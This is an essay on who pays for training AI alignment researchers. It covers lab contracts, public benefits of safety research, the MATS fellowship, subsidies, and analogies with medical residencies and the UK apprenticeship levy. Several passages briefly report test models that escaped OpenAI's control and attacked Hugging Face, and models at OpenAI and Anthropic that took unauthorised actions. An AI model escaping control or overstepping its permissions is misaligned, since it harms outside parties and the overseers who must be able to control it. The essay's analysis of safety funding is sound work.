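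Giving up the shares made the warning more credible, because Coxon no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic, though he still has shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. But the same rule may lead people who share his fears and have more to lose to wait before speaking out. Axios points out that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years and had presumably received their shares.

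A training debt would make it even more expensive to resign in protest. If a researcher's debt started at $250,000 and fell steadily to zero over three years, they would still owe about $222,000 after four months, and no rival would pay off the debt of someone leaving the industry. A non-compete would still let researchers resign, but it could stop them from going straight to a lab they trusted more, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic.

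Companies can use even vested shares to restrict what people say. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI's exit documents let it cancel the vested shares of departing employees who refused to sign a promise not to criticise it. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report and said it had never used them to take anyone's shares.

When training falls only slightly short of paying for itself, a simpler option is to lower the trainee's pay. The $6,000 cut that would let the lab break even in the example is legal in California and leaves the researcher free to go at any time without owing anything. The trainee still has to trust the lab to provide the mentoring, so the lab could promise a set number of hours with a senior researcher and refund the $6,000 if it fell short. The refund would protect a trainee who received no mentoring, although good advice is harder to measure than hours.

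## What the public gains that no lab can charge for

A contract can let a lab keep more of the return on training, at the expense of the researcher or a rival. But some of the return goes to people who have no contract with anyone in the field. If a researcher finds a way to stop models from deceiving people, members of the public benefit even if they buy nothing from the lab that paid for the training.

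### Three returns on the same training

In the running example, a year of training adds $600,000 to a researcher's output over three years. The lab that provides the training expects to get $244,000 of this, rivals expect $56,000, and the trainee gets $300,000. Suppose the researcher also publishes methods that save other labs $100,000, and the work prevents $300,000 of harm to the public. Nobody pays for either benefit. Both figures are invented, and the real benefit to the public could be close to zero or many times $300,000.

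The training is then worth $244,000 to the lab that provides it, $700,000 to all labs and trainees together, and $1 million to everyone.

| Cost of the training | Who would pay for it |
|---:|---|
| Up to $244,000 | The lab alone |
| $244,000 to $300,000 | The lab, if nobody left for a rival |
| $300,000 to $700,000 | Labs and trainees, if they shared the cost |
| $700,000 to $1 million | Labs and trainees would lose money, although the public would gain more than they lost |

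If labs stopped poaching, the lab that trains a researcher would keep the $56,000 that now goes to rivals, and would pay up to $300,000 for the training. If all the labs merged, the merged company would pay more, because it would also get the $100,000 saved by sharing methods. With no rivals bidding for its researchers, it could hold down their pay and so take some of the trainee's $300,000. But even if it took all of that, it would pay no more than $700,000, because it would still receive nothing for preventing harm to the public.

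The training in the example costs only $250,000, so labs and trainees could easily pay for it without counting the public benefit. The public benefit matters more when deciding how long to train someone. Suppose another six months of training would cost $200,000 and be worth $150,000 to labs and trainees and $75,000 to the public. Even the merged company would refuse to pay for it, although society would be $25,000 better off.

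### Why nobody pays for it

Economists call something a public good if one person's use leaves no less for others and the supplier cannot stop people from using it. A published method is a public good, but a researcher's time is not, because two labs cannot both have the same hour of it.

In Becker's model, trainees buy the right amount of training because their skills earn them higher pay. But alignment researchers also produce findings that anyone can read, and they cannot charge for those. Even a trainee with plenty of money would therefore consider only the higher pay and buy too little training.

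A lab could keep its findings secret, but then fewer people would benefit from them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that society probably gets too little exploratory safety research, because the research requires a large upfront investment and others can use the results. The paper suggests that governments could require labs to insure themselves through a company they own jointly. Labs would then in effect share the cost of safety research, and the insurer would also have a reason to prevent some of the harm to the public, because it would pay for accidents. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also recommends that labs work together on safety research, so that competition doesn't push them into a "race to the bottom".

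Preventing accidents also benefits people outside the lab. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that in July 2026, several models OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Research that prevented the attack would have protected Hugging Face without the company paying for it. Other labs would probably have benefited too, since an accident at one lab can make customers and governments more wary of all labs.

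Hugging Face knows who attacked it, but some harm is hard to trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less reason to prevent such harm, as well as harm that is spread thinly or appears late. One of its examples is intimate imagery that people make with AI without the subject's consent, where the victims bear much of the harm.

### What labs gain from safer AI

Labs do receive some of the benefit of safety research, partly because customers will pay more for a reliable model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers, not the supplier's. But agencies will pay more for a safer model, so the supplier still has a reason to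 improve it.

In this model, competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because each can take business from the others by having fewer accidents. The supplier may spend too little, because the agencies keep part of the gain when they bargain over its fee. Suppose the supplier gets half of the gain through a flat subscription, and the benefit to the agencies grows with the square root of what it spends. If the agencies also do some safety training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that the supplier spends only about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. This shortfall doesn't include harm to the wider public, and Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks.

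A lab may also want to protect its reputation. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) suggested that the damage from releasing a risky model could give companies a stronger reason to invest in safety than short-term competition implies. But it still described underinvestment as likely, and noted that nobody had directly studied safety investment in the AI market.

Accidents can be expensive for labs in other ways. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause some training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models. Lawsuits and fines would add to the cost. In Tsoy's model, higher fines lead to more spending on safety, but they also reduce profits and may slow AI adoption.

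None of these costs can grow as large as the harm from the worst accidents. Before its stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth, so human extinction would cost them, as shareholders, no more than bankruptcy would.

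A company may still choose to count benefits it cannot charge for. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people its conduct affects. It must also consider its stated purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. In the running example, the lab would lose $6,000 on training that costs $250,000, so it would need to count only 2% of the $300,000 public benefit to go ahead.

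Outsiders can't easily tell how much weight Anthropic gives to the public in practice. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But a company trying to sell shares has an obvious reason to play these down, whatever it intends.

Staff who care about safety can also push a lab to do more than its profits justify. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development. Fortune attributes the pauses in training partly to such staff pressure, though it says both companies were reportedly still working on more powerful models.

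The signatories also wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, similarly argues that competition makes every frontier company invest too little in safety because falling behind would do them too much harm. These judgements from current and former lab staff suggest that concerned employees reduce underinvestment in safety but do not end it.

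### Alignment work that improves products

Any lab that sells a chatbot has a commercial reason to pay for some alignment research and to train people who can do it. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, grew largely out of alignment research. It can make a model less abusive and more likely to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model better at following instructions.

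Other research has much less commercial value. For example, few customers today would pay extra for evidence that a future model will not hide its aims from its developers. The public may gain most from such research, but a lab has the least financial reason to fund it.

Suppose a trained researcher could make a chatbot more reliable, which is worth $200,000 a year to the lab and $20,000 to the public. The same researcher could instead study deception, which is worth $120,000 a year to the lab and $300,000 to the public. A lab that considers only its own return will choose the chatbot work, although the research on deception is worth in total $200,000 a year more.

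Because the skills are general, paying for more training would not change which work the lab assigns to the researcher. The public gets the larger benefit only if someone also gives the lab a reason to assign the less profitable work, or if the researcher insists on doing that work or leaves to do it elsewhere.

### Whether more safety staff at the labs does good

The same skills can also make models more capable. A researcher who learns to run large experiments on deception could use much of that knowledge to train a more powerful model, and a lab may pay more for that work. People who think AI is advancing too fast would then see the researcher's training as harmful.

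This objection is more serious the more often researchers switch and the more harm they do afterward. Suppose a researcher who stays in alignment benefits the public by $300,000, while one who moves to capabilities work costs it $500,000 by speeding up a dangerous technology. The public then gains on average only if the chance of switching is below 37.5%.

But the lab would probably have filled the capabilities job anyway. If the person it would otherwise have hired would have achieved four-fifths as much, the switch adds only $100,000 of harm, and the public gains as long as the chance of switching is below 75%. Someone who thinks faster AI development could cause extinction would estimate far greater harm, and might oppose the training even if very few people switched.

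Researchers who stay in alignment could still do harm if they make a lab look more responsible than it is. Joe Carlsmith takes this and several related worries seriously in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He is a philosopher who spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, before joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character.

He thinks the technology that companies like Anthropic are building has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He also thinks that in a wiser world nobody would let them try. But he believes Anthropic probably does more good than harm, even though it adds to the race between labs, because a frontier lab can do useful things that outsiders can't do as well. It can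 study alignment on the most advanced models and publish the results, set an example for the industry, and give governments credible evidence of danger.

Carlsmith is less sure of this than he would like. One of his reasons is that he feels worse about the AI landscape when he imagines it without Anthropic, but he points out that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He is also wary of arguments that rely on the company doing the right thing when doing so would be very expensive.

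His case for taking the job does not depend on Anthropic being good for the world overall. He accepts that someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it does. But he thinks a particular person's work can do enough good to outweigh that harm, and gives several alignment researchers at Anthropic as likely examples.

Carlsmith concedes that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who care most about safety, and that he is adding to the problem. To limit any false impression of endorsement, he published his disagreements with the company and got its agreement that he could write without its approval about anything except his work there. He also acknowledged, in the comments under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong, that staff who hold shares can lose a lot of money by choosing safety over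 profit. He planned to accept shares anyway, at least at first, partly to donate some of the money.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has similar fears but draws the opposite conclusion. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he grants that staff have access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that safety work at the companies is not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, partly because it can conflict with the goal of releasing the next model. He thinks the companies' leaders have failed to act on the risks they describe, and that profit and the race constrain them. He wants researchers to join organisations that don't answer to shareholders, such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, which recently received commitments of more than $200 million from the Canadian and German governments.

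Bengio is recruiting for his own organisation, though he presumably founded it because he believes the argument. The harder problem is that an individual alignment researcher could still do more good inside a lab than outside, even if labs are failing to slow down. Bengio's argument is strongest for people whose work would be nearly as good elsewhere and weaker for those who need unreleased models, unless so many leave that the labs have to change course.

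Carlsmith's argument has a different limit because it is about one person and one company. He says he feels more comfortable at Anthropic than he would at some of its competitors. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a guide to the same decision, notes that making your own lab more powerful may be good if it is unusually responsible, but that not every lab can be. Someone who wants labs in general to have more alignment researchers therefore needs a different argument, such as that these researchers will make each lab's models safer or publish findings everyone can use.

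Public benefit also depends on whether labs let safety staff work with outsiders. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak and to work as they used to. OpenAI said the researchers had broken its policies on sensitive information, which they dispute, according to the Associated Press. Whoever is right, staff who became more cautious as a result would share less with outside evaluators.

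Bengio's advice is about where alignment researchers should work, so it does not imply that the world should train fewer of them. Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. Such a move may benefit the public more than staying would, because an outside evaluator can warn people about risks that a lab would rather keep quiet. A lab that cares only about profit has little reason to train someone who might leave to do that.

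## Fellowships paid for by donors

Donors can pay for training that a profit-seeking lab would refuse to fund, because they need not care which employer the researcher joins. If a fellow learns to test models for deception and then goes to an outside evaluator such as METR, the training still serves a donor who wanted safer AI. Nonprofit fellowships depend on donors like this. At MATS, the largest of them, donors pay for stipends and computing, labs and research institutes lend mentors, and any employer can hire the fellows afterwards.

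### Who pays for a place at MATS

For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing over twelve weeks. The computing budget was half what Larkin's figures implied. MATS also provided housing, meals, travel and a research manager. While raising money for MATS around the end of 2025, Ryan Kidd put the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800, which leaves about $14,000 for everything besides the stipend and computing. In an appeal about a year earlier, he had asked for $35,000.

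The cost has since risen. The stipend and computing budget that MATS advertises for summer 2027 add up to $43,200, excluding housing and staff. About three-quarters of fellows also stay beyond the first twelve weeks for a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS will pay winter 2027 fellows $7,680 a month during the extension, or about $92,000 for a full year.

Kidd described MATS as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving", formerly called Open Philanthropy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy also give to MATS. Smaller donors gave enough through Manifund, a crowdfunding site, to pay for about 11 more fellows.

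Mentors from the labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and nonprofits such as Redwood Research volunteer their time. The table gives rough figures for summer 2026, again assuming four hours of mentoring a week and a mid-range Anthropic salary.

| Who bears the cost | What they provide | Cost over twelve weeks |
|---|---|---:|
| Donors | Stipend, computing, housing, travel and staff | $40,800 |
| The mentor's employer | Four hours a week of a senior researcher's time | $10,000 |
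| A fellow who left a $150,000 job | Lost salary, less the stipend | $20,000 |

A recent graduate may give up no salary, but a software engineer who leaves a $250,000 job gives up about $43,000 after the stipend, slightly more than the donors spend.

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026 and roughly 120 received offers, or one in 18. These figures come from an unsigned analysis (MATS, 2026). Someone working for MATS almost certainly wrote it, since it uses the programme's internal application records and includes advice on the next selection round. The programme has nearly doubled in size since winter 2023–24, when it took 63 people, and in 2026 it moved from two cohorts a year to three.

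MATS reported that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 worked on AI safety or security. More than 200 were at employers including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the AI Security Institute, RAND and Redwood. That total combines labs with nonprofits and a government body, so it doesn't show how much the donors' money helps the labs. About 10% of these alumni had co-founded an organisation, such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

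Other nonprofit programmes divide the cost differently. SPAR's trainees cover much of it by contributing unpaid hours, which made the programme cheap to expand, and it took about 300 people in one round. LASR Labs takes only 12 to 16 at a time, according to *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes (Thomas-Walters, 2026). Astra, which former MATS staff helped to relaunch, lasts five months, which gives mentors more time to assess each fellow.

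### What changes for trainees and labs

The newcomer in the earlier example needed $160,000 in cash for a year of training and could not borrow it. Because donors pay for MATS, its fellows need no savings and owe nothing if their research goes badly. The donors bear the risk of failure instead, and can spread it over a hundred or more fellows.

Donors also have no reason to hide which trainees are good. A lab that pays for a trial hopes to learn about a trainee's ability before its rivals do, while a donor gains if every employer learns it. Hiring managers want this information, and in the MATS interviews on talent needs they said the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with that person, or a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who had.

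This arrangement gives labs a selfish reason to lend mentors. In the earlier example, ten trials at $100,000 each found one star worth an extra $3 million, so a lab had to keep a third of that value to break even. If donors pay for everything except $10,000 of the mentor's time per trial, ten trials cost the lab $100,000, and it needs to keep only a thirtieth to break even. Its mentors also rank the applicants they want and watch the chosen ones for twelve weeks, so they know before anyone else whom to hire.

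But a lab that can hire people trained at a donor's expense has less need to train its own. Suppose donors spend $4.1 million on 100 places, and labs respond by dropping 40 fellowships they would have funded at $140,000 each. The field has then trained only 60 more people, and the labs have saved $5.6 million, more than the donors spent.

Stockinger and Zwick suspected something similar in Germany, where employers seemed to train less if they could easily hire apprentices who had left other firms. Anthropic has not obviously behaved this way, since it took more than 200 fellows of its own while MATS was expanding. But demand for researchers was growing fast then, and Anthropic might have taken more fellows without MATS.

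Mentors' hours are harder to track than fellowships. A senior researcher who spends four hours a week on a MATS fellow may have four fewer for a colleague who is learning to lead projects. In that case, the number of fellows would still rise, but donors would be paying to move mentoring towards beginners and away from the stage where undertraining seems most likely.

### How much of the training is additional

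Additionality is the share of funded training that would not have happened without the funding. Suppose donors pay $40,800 each for 100 places, and 75 of the fellows later work in AI safety, the share MATS now reports for alumni who finished before 2026. The donors have spent $54,400 for each of those 75 fellows. But if 45 of the 75 would have entered the field anyway, the programme has added only 30 people, at $136,000 each.

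Thomas-Walters adds a second condition, that the employer could not have filled the job with someone equally good. If employers could have done so for 20 of the 30, the programme added ten researchers at $408,000 each. This condition may be too strict, because the person who would have got the job might find other work in the field. The condition is most convincing where good applicants outnumber jobs, as they seem to among juniors.

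Kidd replied in the comments that MATS mainly aims to get people into safety careers faster. That could matter a good deal. If the 45 who would have come anyway each started six months earlier, they would add more than 22 years of work between them. Ten additional researchers who each stayed for three years would add 30. But the early starters would add this much only if employers had room for them when they arrived.

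One donor's money can also replace another's. If a small donor pays for a fellowship place that Coefficient Giving would otherwise have funded, the number of places stays the same.

None of the 17 programmes in the audit, including MATS, Astra, LASR Labs, SPAR and Anthropic's fellowship, had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results. LASR Labs' claim that 90% of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security appeared only in recruitment posts.

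Kidd wrote that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never published the results. So the main funder may know much more than outsiders do. Another commenter objected that choosing the best available grant is different from measuring what a programme caused.

### What alumni say about MATS

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% were working or interning on alignment or on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that isn't aligned. Another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

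When MATS asked respondents what would have happened without the program, 78% said a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened, but that figure combines the two answers. 10% said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months.

Thomas-Walters points to a different answer, that 30% would have taken part without any stipend. This shows only that they didn't need the stipend. The argument is that people that keen would probably have entered alignment research anyway, but they might not have found an equally good mentor. If 30% of a cohort of 120 had gone without the $15,000, MATS would have saved $540,000, enough for 13 more places. It is difficult to identify these people, since few applicants would volunteer to give up the stipend.

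MATS cut its stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24 after alumni said they would have come for less. The summer 2027 stipend works out to $40 an hour again for a 40-hour week, though prices have risen since.

Only one of the MATS alumni who responded in 2024, or 1.4%, was working on capabilities. MATS later corrected its list of alumni working on capabilities from five to three, two of whom had replied too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic, and one of those two also worked on alignment. The third was at an incubator working on startups meant to make AI safer.

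Counting the late replies would raise the share to about 4%. Alumni who had moved into capabilities may also have been less willing to answer a survey from a safety programme. If one in ten of the roughly 85 who didn't respond had moved, the overall share would be about 6%. On the last section's invented figures, the share would have to reach 37.5% for the harm from switching to cancel the public benefit. Someone who expects much more harm from faster AI development could still object.

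A smaller follow-up, five months after a four-month extension in 2024, had less encouraging results. MATS heard from 18 of the 36 participants. Of those 18, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, but three had no job or funding. Although most had wanted to join a frontier lab, MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to and succeeded. One person did join a lab, in a technical role outside safety. Five months is early, and the later alumni figures suggest that prospects improved, but at this stage the difficulty was finding a job after the training.

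MATS ran a larger survey in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 people replied. MATS had about 450 alumni by then, so if it asked them all, just over a quarter replied. It published an analysis of 106 of the respondents in the same unsigned series as the admissions figures, and warned there that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to take part.

Its employment figures are hard to use. Going by the percentages for each cohort, 101 of the 106 worked at an AI safety organisation and 86 at a frontier lab, so at least 81 people must be in both categories. The share at a frontier lab is 100% in the newest cohort, which can barely have finished the summer programme. The frontier-lab category must be much broader than its name or contain an error, so we can't use it to work out how many alumni Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ.

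The analysis is also inconsistent about why MATS helped. Its summary stresses connections and credentials and plays down skill. But when alumni named the ways MATS had helped them, they mentioned better research or technical skills most often (32 times), followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a mentor's reference (21). The summary's interpretation holds only if the last three are combined, and because alumni could name several benefits, those 75 mentions come from an unknown number of people.

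How much a fellowship adds depends on whether it improves fellows' research skills or mainly their CVs. A fellow who has become a better researcher can do more wherever they work. If the main gain is a better CV, the fellow may take a job that would otherwise have gone to someone just as able. Credentials still help the field somewhat by saving employers time and reducing bad hires, but less than new skills do.

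### Applicants just above and below the line

A stronger study design, which economists call regression discontinuity, compares people who narrowly won a fellowship with people who narrowly missed one. Small differences in score near the cut-off are largely luck, so if the two groups' careers then differ sharply, the fellowship is probably the cause.

*The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) studied fellowships that the US National Institutes of Health awarded to scientists who had recently finished a doctorate. The data covered every application from 1980 to 2000, including the unsuccessful ones. A fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%. A conventional regression across all the applicants gave a similar estimate.

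Since one extra paper was a 20% increase, similar scientists without the fellowship published about five papers and those with it about six. So about five of every six papers by the fellows near the cut-off would have appeared anyway. If surveyed, the fellows might well have credited the money with a larger share of their papers.

An effect of this size could still justify the cost of a MATS place. If a researcher's work is worth $250,000 a year, making it 20% more valuable adds $50,000 a year, which covers the $40,800 cost within ten months. But a paper count is a crude measure of value, and rejected applicants in medical research had far more other jobs and sources of funding than those in alignment research have.

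Thomas-Walters proposes a similar study of AI safety fellowships. It would measure whether applicants were working full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the fellowship's decision. Researchers could get most of this information from public profiles and conference papers, without another survey, but they would need consent or another legal basis to use old applications.

Luck seems to play a large part in selection. Application data explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows, depending on the cohort. Over three cohorts, scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they then did.

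However, MATS's admissions process makes the design harder to apply. In summer 2026, about 600 applicants to its main research track passed a scored stage, and mentors then ranked the ones they wanted. Mentors almost never chose applicants near the bottom of that 600, so people just above the cutoff would have had almost as little chance of a place as people just below it. The better comparison is between the last people to receive offers and the roughly 63 people on the waiting list.

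One cohort would be too small to detect a modest effect. If 75% of fellows and 65% of people on the waiting list ended up in AI safety, a study would need around 325 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. MATS runs three cohorts a year, so it would need nearly two years to collect that many from its waiting lists. Pooling several programmes would be quicker.

Many people on the waiting list will join Astra, LASR Labs or a lab's own fellowship instead. The comparison would then measure how much better MATS is than the next programme. That difference is probably small, even if fellowships as a whole do a great deal of good. The comparison would also provide little evidence about the strongest fellows, who were never near the cut-off and may produce most of the value.

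### Whether the real limit is mentors

Many people in the field would attribute a shortage of trained researchers to a lack of senior people who can supervise, not to poaching. The MATS interviews showed this lack even at organisations with funding. If it is the only cause, giving labs a larger share of the return on training would not produce much more training.

The two explanations overlap more than they seem to. Suppose an hour of a senior researcher's time is worth $600 to the lab if spent on research. An hour of mentoring adds $1,000 to a junior's future output, of which the lab keeps $400. The lab chooses research, juniors get too little attention, and a hiring manager would truthfully report a shortage of mentors, but the cause is that the lab keeps too little of the return. If the hour of mentoring added only $500, research would be the better use of the time overall, and mentors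 would be scarce without any undertraining.

Nobody seems to have measured what an hour of mentoring adds, but MATS's growth shows that the supply of mentors can expand. MATS had 20 mentors for 63 fellows in winter 2023–24. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) reports 57 mentors for 98 fellows in summer 2025. By summer 2026, there were about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. The number of mentors grew about fivefold in two and a half years, while the number of fellows nearly doubled.

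These mentors may not be equally good, and some probably share a fellow or give only an hour or two a week. In the 2024 survey, the mentors alumni found less useful generally had little time or little mentoring experience. So the figures are consistent with a shortage of the best mentors alongside a fair number of others willing to help.

A few large, well-established organisations in the interviews had the capacity to take on more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them. More mentors or a better return on training would not help them.

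### What donors can do about it

Money can make each mentor's time go further by paying for staff such as MATS's research managers, who keep projects on schedule and help with papers. Fellows found this help more useful during the 2024 extension than in the main programme, largely because their mentors were less involved by then. A manager who can't judge whether an idea is promising can't replace a senior researcher, but can keep deadlines from taking up the fellow's time with one.

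In the 2024 survey, 82% of MATS alumni said their peers were the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentors. Donors can pay for a shared office in Berkeley or London far more easily than they can find another mentor like Neel Nanda.

Donors could also pay for mentoring. In the example, the lab would need $200 an hour to prefer mentoring to research. Four hours a week for twelve weeks would cost $9,600, adding about a quarter to the cost of a place. Since MATS's mentors already volunteer, the money would do more good if it paid for mentoring contributors who are learning to lead, who mostly do not get volunteer mentors. A donor would have to check that the lab was not charging for mentoring it had planned to give anyway.

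Better references would cost much less. Employers told MATS that they learn little from ordinary academic recommendations because every professor praises their students. They wanted a mentor they knew to give each fellow a structured assessment covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would help employers give their limited supervision to the people most likely to benefit, though it would not increase the number of mentors.

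Employers disagreed about how long a trial should last. Some proposed four-week trials, which could screen four or five times as many candidates. But even three months is often too short to tell someone who can work independently from someone who does well under close supervision. Short trials would therefore find good contributors more cheaply but would not identify future leads.

The interviews also suggest that donors should worry about which skills they pay for. Organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors who mainly run experiments, because AI would take over that work. Most of the technical organisations expected people who can start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years.

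Longer placements are the most direct way to produce such people, and eventually more mentors. Kidd wrote that MATS planned a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. If the residency paid Anthropic's mid-range salary, a two-year place would cost $850,000, as much as 20 ordinary fellowships at the 2026 price. Twenty more beginners would need about 80 hours of mentoring a week in total, while one more mentor could supply perhaps eight hours a week for years.

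## Public money, training levies and service obligations

Donors can spend only their own money. A government can tax everyone to pay for training, or use a training levy to tax only the employers that gain from it. It can also pay for someone's education in return for a service obligation, a period of work in a given sector.

| Instrument | Who pays | What it rewards | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
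| Subsidy | Taxpayers | Taking on trainees | Most of the training would have happened anyway |
| Training levy | Employers in the industry | Spending on whatever counts as training | Employers relabel courses they already run, or treat the levy as a tax |
| Service obligation | Taxpayers, and trainees who do not serve | Working for approved employers | Those employers stop hiring, or trainees buy their way out |

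No government seems to have tried any of these on alignment researchers at scale, so the evidence comes from American doctors, British apprentices and American cybersecurity students.

### What a subsidy buys

Suppose a government pays labs $10,000 for each junior alignment researcher they train, and labs train 100. If they would have trained 90 of them anyway, the government has spent $1 million to get ten more, or $100,000 for each. The cost per extra trainee is the subsidy per trainee divided by its additionality, the share of trainees who would not have been trained without it. Additionality is 10% in this example. If it were 50%, each extra trainee would cost $20,000.

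The $900,000 paid for the other 90 is a gift from taxpayers to labs. Society loses much less than that, because the labs still have the money. The loss comes from taxes discouraging some work and investment. If that loss is 25 cents per dollar of tax, raising $1 million costs the economy $250,000, or $25,000 per extra trainee. In the running example, a year of training costs $250,000 and adds $600,000 to a researcher's output. Half of that goes to the researcher as higher pay and half to employers, so together they gain $350,000, before counting any benefit to the public. A badly aimed subsidy could therefore still be worthwhile, although voters might object to paying some of the richest companies in the world.

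The subsidy must also be large enough to cover the lab's shortfall. A payment of $10,000 changes the decision of a lab that is $6,000 short of breaking even, as in the running example, but not that of a lab that is $50,000 short.

The government could spend less by paying only for places above last year's number. If labs trained 90 people last year and 100 this year, it would spend $100,000, or $10,000 per extra trainee. But labs that expected this scheme would have a reason to train fewer people beforehand. In a fast-growing field, last year's number also goes out of date quickly, so the government would pay for places that labs would have added anyway. If labs would have grown from 90 places to 120 without help, it would pay for at least 30 such places.

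### Who pays for a doctor's training

American doctors spend three years or more after medical school as residents, treating hospital patients under supervision. The federal government spends over $15 billion a year on this training, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Graduate Medical Education That Meets the Nation's Health Needs* (2014). Much of it comes from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. The National Academies describe two kinds of Medicare payment. Direct payments cover costs such as residents' salaries and their teachers' time. Indirect payments raise the rates Medicare pays teaching hospitals for treating patients.

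Chandra, Khullar and Wilensky (2014), in *The Economics of Graduate Medical Education*, argue that residents already pay for all of this training by accepting low wages, as Becker's theory predicts. If a resident's work is worth $130,000 a year to the hospital, teaching costs $60,000 and the resident earns $70,000, the hospital breaks even without a subsidy. If Medicare then adds $50,000, the hospital gains $50,000 for training it could already provide without a loss.

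Teaching hospitals have higher costs than other hospitals. Newhouse and Wilensky (2001) attribute the difference to a different kind of care, to sicker patients than the records show, and to clinical research. They propose that Medicare pay for the extra cost of patient care and that any subsidy for training come from general taxes.

In 1997 Congress capped the number of residents Medicare would pay for at each hospital at about its 1996 level, which allows a rough test of whether hospitals train residents only because of the subsidy. If they did, growth should have largely stopped. Edward Salsberg and colleagues reported in 2008 that the number of residents in accredited programmes rose 8%, from 98,143 in 1997 to 106,012 in 2007. Hospitals were evidently willing to train many of the additional residents without Medicare's training payments, which supports Chandra and colleagues.

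The test is weak, though, because nobody can say how many medical residents there would have been without the cap. The US population also grew by about 10% over the same decade, so the number of residents per person fell slightly. Much of the growth in residents was in narrow specialties, where a trainee's work may be worth more to a hospital, so the cap could have limited training in general practice even while the total rose.

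The cap also means that a hospital already at its limit gets nothing from Medicare for training one more resident, so the subsidy works like a fixed grant for having trained residents in 1996. This is the reverse of a scheme that pays only for additional places. The cap also favours the regions that had the most residents then. Congress has since added only 1,200 places, 1,000 in 2020 and 200 in 2022.

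Chandra and colleagues suggest funding trainees instead of hospitals, by forgiving the loans of those who choose primary care or giving them tuition vouchers. This changes the aim from producing more doctors to influencing what work they do. Similar support for people who do alignment research would give them a reason to refuse if a lab assigned them to more profitable work.

### The UK apprenticeship levy

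Since April 2017, UK employers with a pay bill above £3 million a year have paid an apprenticeship levy. According to the National Audit Office's *The apprenticeships programme*, the levy is 0.5% of the pay bill, and employers could reclaim what they paid with a 10% top-up from the government. A £15,000 allowance is deducted from the levy. An employer in England with a pay bill of £10 million therefore paid £35,000 and had £38,500 to spend on training apprentices. It lost any money it had not used within 24 months.

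Fewer people started apprenticeships after the levy was introduced, even though an employer that has paid it can train apprentices at no further charge, beyond their wages, until the money runs out. In the first few months, starts were 59% lower than a year earlier, and in the next quarter they were still 26.5% below the previous level, according to the CVER (2018), a research centre on vocational education. London Economics' *Exploring trends in apprenticeship training around the introduction of the Apprenticeship Levy* (2020) also found a significant fall, from about half a million starts a year. The Fabian Society's *Levying Up* (2025) put the fall at 31% and reported that starts had dropped three times as fast in the north-east of England as in London.

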